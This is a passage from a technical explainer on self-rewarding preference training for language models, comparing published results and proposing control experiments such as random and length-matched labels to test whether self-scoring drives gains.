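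- $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that response and the runner-up.

The sign $\lesssim$ means that the formula omits constants and logarithmic factors. The start model's uncertainty appears only in $B_T$, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The paper also proves that a single round can fail on a substantial share of prompts if the start model is unsure enough. Repeated rounds can therefore make a model confident even if it started out unsure.

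The result covers only the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem with probability 60%, the right answer with 30% and something else with 10%. In the simplest case, with $\beta = 1$ and perfect training, each round squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The wrong answer rises to 78% after one round and 94% after two, while the right answer falls to 20% and then 6%. This still meets the theorem's definition of success. If the right answer had started at 60%, it would have risen in the same way, so such a loop helps on questions where the model's most likely answer is already correct.

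The bound is also very loose for long responses. If the model gives its most likely next token a probability of at most 90% at each of 200 steps, the full response has a probability below one in a billion. Even with $\gamma\delta = 1$ and without the omitted factors, $n$ would have to exceed 1.4 billion before the bound fell below 100%, but Yuan and colleagues trained on fewer than 7,000 pairs per round.

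Three further differences separate the proof from a loop with a judge:

- A judge's score need not follow the model's own probabilities. In the Mistral loop of Zhou and colleagues, the judge and the DPO-implied reward disagreed on about half of the pairs. That reward is not the raw log-probability either, but it also comes from the model's probabilities and not from a written verdict.
- The training step in the proof fits the size of each difference in reward, whereas ordinary DPO uses only the order of the two responses.
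- The proof assumes that the set of possible models contains the ideal solution to each round's training problem. The paper works out the case of linear softmax models, which are much simpler than language models, and leaves an extension to full Transformers, the networks behind current language models, to future work.

The paper notes that its exponential term matches the early gains and later plateaus in published self-rewarding experiments. But a loop also levels off if its judge can no longer distinguish good responses from better ones, so a plateau doesn't show what caused it. The proof makes it plausible that repeated self-training can sharpen preferences a model already has, but it gives no reason to expect a judge-scored loop to produce more correct answers.

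### Checking instructions with a program

Accuracy tests don't use the judge, but they mostly measure something other than instruction following. IFEval measures instruction following directly, using requests that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Wang, He and colleagues report an IFEval score.

IFEval would be a particularly useful test for this loop. A model that has learned to write at length may break a word limit, and a judge impressed by the content may overlook that, but a program would count the words. IFEval doesn't measure the quality of the text, so a developer would still need win rates or human raters for that. But if the win rate rose while the same model's IFEval score fell, the loop would have made the model's responses more appealing while making it worse at doing exactly what users asked.

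## Comparing the loop with other training from the same start model

A gain over the start model shows that the training worked, but not that self-scoring caused the gain. The loop also trains the model on thousands of new prompts, on its own responses, and on rejected responses as well as chosen ones. These changes might raise the win rate no matter where the scores came from. To isolate the effect of self-scoring, researchers have to change one part of the training at a time and keep the same start model.

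The reference point matters too. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the ordinary loop's length-controlled win rate ended 12.6 points above the released model's leaderboard score, and that rise has three parts:

| Stage | Length-controlled win rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, leaderboard score | 22.92% | |
| Released model, researchers' own measurement | 24.57% | +1.65 |
| After fine-tuning on judge-training data | 25.47% | +0.90 |
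| After four rounds of the loop | 35.49% | +10.02 |

The loop accounts for 10.0 points, or 80%. If the researchers tested the start model the same way as the released one, the judge-training data added less than a point, which could easily be chance.

### Training only on the best responses

The simplest alternative, called rejection sampling, is to fine-tune the model only on its own highest-scoring responses. This still uses the model's own scores but replaces DPO with supervised training.

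Yuan and colleagues added 11,254 top-scored responses to the supervised training data of their Llama 2 model. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the fine-tuned baseline and lost 30%, so the extra examples did not improve the model.

Wang and colleagues ran rejection sampling for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B, along with two versions of SPIN, a method that uses DPO with a fixed reference answer as the chosen response. In ordinary SPIN, the current model writes the rejected response. In their SPIN-Fair version, the rejected response is the lowest-scoring of several that the current model writes. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

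| Model | Rejection sampling | SPIN | SPIN-Fair | Self-rewarding loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start model | 8.73% | 8.73% | 8.73% | 8.73% |
| After round 1 | 9.04% | 5.63% | 7.37% | 13.29% |
| After round 2 | 9.58% | 7.09% | 7.82% | 17.00% |
| After round 3 | 8.82% | 4.97% | 5.83% | 17.54% |
| After round 4 | 6.63% | 8.93% | 9.82% | 19.92% |

Rejection sampling peaked 0.9 points above the start model, well within the margin of error of about 2.8 points, while the loop gained 11.2 points. The model's own scores were therefore useful for building preference pairs but not for choosing examples to imitate. This is probably because the model could already write its highest-scoring responses, so imitating them teaches it little. DPO also uses the contrast with a worse response, and can keep pushing the model away from the worse response and toward the better one.

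### Fixed answers and fresh responses

SPIN shows that repeated DPO is not enough either. It used DPO with new model responses in every round, but neither version clearly improved on the start model.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed chosen answers, which do not improve as the model does. The start model had also already been trained on answers from the same collection, so it may have had little left to learn from them. The chosen and rejected responses also come from different writers, so the model can learn to separate them by habits of style or length unrelated to quality.

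The response lengths fit this last explanation. Under SPIN, the average went from 1,324 characters to 1,712, 1,150, 1,705 and 1,404 in successive rounds, and SPIN-Fair's average also rose and fell in those rounds. If the model's own responses, which are the rejected ones, tend to be longer than the reference answers, DPO may shorten the next model's responses too much. The following round then pushes toward longer responses.

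Keeping old responses on the rejected side had the opposite effect. In another experiment with the same start model, Wang and colleagues took the chosen response from the current model as usual. For the rejected response, they used the start model's lowest-scoring response whenever it scored below the current model's worst. The length-controlled win rate reached 25.73% after four rounds, 5.8 points above the ordinary loop, with a margin of error of about 4 points on the difference. Some of this advantage may come from having seven extra responses per prompt to choose from.

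Both versions used the model's own scores, so the difference came from how the researchers built the pairs. If researchers change the scorer and the pairing rule together, they cannot attribute the result to either one alone.

### Using a separate model to score responses

The most direct test of self-scoring is to keep the loop but have an external reward model score the responses. Three studies did this and got different results.

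| Start model | Scorer | Rounds | Length-controlled, before | Length-controlled, after | Raw, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | The model itself | 3 | 10.65% | 10.74% | 7.22% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | Skywork-Reward | 3 | 10.18% | 15.91% | 10.68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 4 | 8.73% | 19.92% | 19.69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AutoJ 6B | 4 | 8.73% | 20.95% | 22.36% |
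| Llama 3.1 8B | AutoJ 13B | 4 | 8.73% | 19.59% | 28.94% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with judge training | The model itself | 1 | 25.47% | 26.93% | 27.12% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with judge training | Starling-RM-34B | 1 | 25.47% | 24.63% | Not reported |

Zhou and colleagues' Mistral comparison clearly favours the external model, whose final length-controlled win rate was 5.2 points higher, with a margin of about 3.3. They chose this model, Skywork-Reward, for its strong results on tests of reward models, and it replaced their own training judge, which did no better than chance on RewardBench.

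Using a third scorer, the DPO-implied reward, raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.66% to 14.15%. So the model did contain some useful preference information of its own, but prompting it to act as a judge did not extract that information well.

Wang and colleagues' Llama 3.1 comparison includes AutoJ, a language model built for judging responses. They conclude that its 13-billion-parameter version scores responses better than the model being trained does. Training with AutoJ 13B's scores did lead by 9.3 points on raw win rate and by 13.8 to 8.8 on Arena-Hard. But the final length-controlled win rates were almost equal, and even AutoJ 13B's best round (21.43%) was only 1.5 points above the loop's. The large gap between its raw and length-controlled rates suggests that AutoJ 13B gave higher scores to longer responses, and the default Arena-Hard score doesn't correct for length.

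Gains on the length-controlled measure were 11 or 12 points with all three scorers, so most of the loop's gain on this start model doesn't depend on the model scoring itself. A different judge of adequate quality did about as well even though it stayed the same throughout training, which doesn't support the idea that the judge has to improve along with the model.

The third comparison is weak evidence for self-scoring. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* compares Starling's 24.63% with the 27.85% reached by its own method, which also trains the judge. The ordinary loop reached 26.93%, only 2.3 points above Starling, and the margin of error is over 4 points. One round is also a short test. Liu and colleagues obtained a very large length-controlled gain with the same reward model over three rounds, using a different start model and a length penalty.

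These results suggest that an external scorer helps when it judges this particular model's responses better than the training judge does. A high score on a general test of reward models doesn't guarantee that. Zhou and colleagues point out that an external model learns from other models' responses and may be less accurate on responses that change from round to round. An external scorer that prefers long responses more strongly than the training judge does can also raise the raw win rate without improving the length-controlled one.

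### A small reward model with a different loss

The strongest competing result from Llama-3-8B-Instruct comes from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024). Its method, SPPO, raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 22.92% to 31.73%, 35.15% and then 38.77% over three rounds. The self-rewarding loop reached 35.49% after four rounds. SPPO scored responses with PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, trained on human preference data.

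The 3.3-point difference is within the margin of error of about 4.7 points, and the two methods differed in their prompts as well as their scorer. SPPO used 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, while the loop used 20,000 prompts written by Llama 2-Chat. After its first 20,000 prompts, SPPO had reached 31.73%, which is below the loop's final result with the same number of prompts.

SPPO also has its own loss. In the notation used for DPO, its simplest form for one pair is

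$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \big(\beta\,d(y_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2 + \big(\beta\,d(y_l) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2$$

Unlike DPO, SPPO sets a separate target for each response's log-probability ratio, so the chosen response should become more probable and the rejected one less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, log ratios of +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one give an SPPO loss of 0.13, while −1 and −6 give 0.37. The DPO loss is 0.47 in both cases.

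Wu and colleagues measured the effect of the loss by training Mistral-7B-Instruct with both methods, using the same prompts and PairRM as the scorer.

| Model | DPO, length-controlled | SPPO, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Start model | 17.11% | 17.11% |
| After round 1 | 23.81% | 24.79% |
| After round 2 | 24.23% | 26.89% |
| After round 3 | 22.30% | 28.53% |

The methods were close after one round, but SPPO was 6.2 points ahead after three. A gap of that size could account for SPPO's whole lead over the self-rewarding loop on Llama 3. A fair test of the scorer would use PairRM with the loop's DPO loss, or the training judge with SPPO's loss.

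Even the DPO result depends on who runs the training. Snorkel had earlier trained the same Mistral model with PairRM and three rounds of DPO, and its published model scores 26.39%, compared with 22.30% for the DPO run in this experiment. That 4-point difference is about as large as the sampling margin, so a single weak run is poor evidence against a method.

### One pass or several

The loop changes its training data in every round, so a gain from later rounds can come from new prompts, responses or scores. In the reruns by Wang and colleagues, the first round accounted for 41% to 83% of the final length-controlled gain in the four models that clearly improved. Each later round used 5,000 new prompts, so the rest of the gain may come partly from the additional data.

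Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared offline DPO with iterative DPO under more controlled conditions. They used a reward model both to label pairs of dialogue responses and to evaluate the results, so it defined what counted as a good response. For offline DPO, they trained once on these pairs. For iterative DPO, they trained a separate preference model on the same pairs, then used it to score new responses in each of three rounds.

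With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, offline DPO won 78.6% of comparisons with the start model. Iterative DPO won 53.0% after one round, 78.0% after two and 84.3% after three, but it took 2.67 hours to train, nearly three times as long as offline DPO's 0.92 hours.

Zhang and colleagues argue that much of the advantage comes from the separate preference model and not only from training on fresh responses. They tested this with a version of offline DPO that mixes the original labels with the preference model's probabilities instead of treating every label as certain. The resulting model won 82.7% of comparisons with the start model, and its training used no newly generated responses.

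That recovers 71% of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. But it recovers only about a third of the gap in average reward, raising the gain over the start model from 1.22 points to 1.39, compared with 1.71 for iterative DPO. Fresh responses therefore still seem to help. The experiment had no self-scoring, but it shows why a loop should be compared with one long round on the same total number of prompts, as well as with its own first round.

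### Random labels and labels based on length

Random labels would remove the information in the scores while leaving the rest of the loop unchanged, which none of the comparisons above does. For each prompt, the developer takes two of the model's responses and randomly labels one as chosen and the other as rejected.

In principle, such labels should teach the model nothing. Let $m$ be the DPO margin between two responses, $\beta\,[d(y_1) - d(y_2)]$. If either one is equally likely to be the chosen response, the expected loss is

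$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is lowest at $m = 0$, where the model's preference between the two responses matches the reference model's. In practice, each pair gets only one label, and the model can memorize it. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained with DPO could fully memorize randomly flipped labels, while a separate preference model built on the same network could not. A random-label run might still change how the model writes, and any resulting gain in its win rate would be unrelated to the quality of the scores.

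The closest available evidence comes from another experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues reversed some of the original labels before training. The figures are win rates against the start model.

| Labels reversed | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 53.0% | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| 30% | 66.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% | 67.2% |
| 45% | 52.1% | 24.4% | 18.7% | 16.8% |

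With 30% of the labels reversed, more rounds still helped. With 45% reversed, one offline pass left the model about as good as before, while iterative DPO made it much worse. A preference model trained on the noisy data did the scoring, so this is not a true random-label test. That model could learn a wrong rule and apply it consistently in every round, whereas errors in coin-flip labels would follow no pattern.

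A preference for length is one such rule, so it needs its own control. Always choosing the longest of four responses and rejecting the shortest would be too extreme, because the chosen response would be about 820 characters longer on average if lengths have a standard deviation of 400 characters, as in the earlier example. The average gap for the judge with a slight preference for length is about 165 characters.

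A fairer version matches that smaller gap. Two random responses differ in length by about 450 characters on average, so choosing the longer one 68% of the time makes the chosen response about 165 characters longer on average. These labels contain the judge's preference for length but no other information about the responses. If training on them reproduced the loop's raw gain, length alone would be enough to explain it. If it also reproduced the length-controlled gain, the judge's assessment of quality would not be needed to explain that gain either.

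### A minimal set of comparison runs

One check that needs no training is to have the start model write several responses to each benchmark prompt and the training judge pick the best. If these picks do not beat randomly selected responses, the training judge's scores reflect little of what the evaluation judge rewards. When Wu and colleagues had PairRM pick the best of 16 responses from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 17.11% to 22.45%, while the average response became shorter. One round of DPO with the same scorer reached 23.81%, only slightly more.

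If the judge passes this check, five more training runs would distinguish between the main explanations. Each should use the same start model, prompts, number of preference pairs, number of DPO steps and length-control rule as the loop.

| Comparison run | If it does as well as the loop | If the loop does clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | The gain does not depend on the scores | The labels contribute to the gain |
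| Labels with matched length preference | Length is enough to explain the gain | The scores contain other useful information |
| Start model as judge in every round | Updating the judge adds nothing | The updated judge gives better labels |
| External reward model | Self-scoring has no special advantage | The training judge suits these responses better |
| All prompts in one round | Repeating the loop adds nothing | Fresh responses or new scores help |

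If training with the external reward model does clearly better than the loop, the loop's judge is limiting the gain, and improving that judge is more promising than adding rounds. The run with the start model as judge tests the original argument for self-rewarding training most directly, because it keeps self-scoring but prevents the judge from changing.

Self-scoring takes a lot of compute, so two training runs with equal numbers of pairs and training steps can differ in total compute. The Llama 3 loop in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* generated 140,000 responses and about 1.5 million judgements. If each judgement used the full 100 words that the scoring prompt allows, the model wrote about 1,100 words of judgement for each response of about 330 words. A small reward model writes no judgements, so the same amount of generated text would provide about four times as many responses.

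A developer deciding which method to use should therefore do a second training run with the external reward model and use the saved compute for more prompts. SPPO did something similar, generating 300,000 responses, more than twice as many as the loop, but probably only about half as much text in total. If the second run beats the loop and the equal-data run did not, self-scoring works but is a poor use of the compute.

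The finished models should also be compared head to head, because this gives a smaller margin of error. On 805 prompts, the margin is about 3.5 points for a head-to-head win rate and about 4.7 for the difference between two separate win rates near 35%. If the budget doesn't cover every run, the run with matched length preference should come first, because it needs no scorer and tests the simplest alternative explanation.
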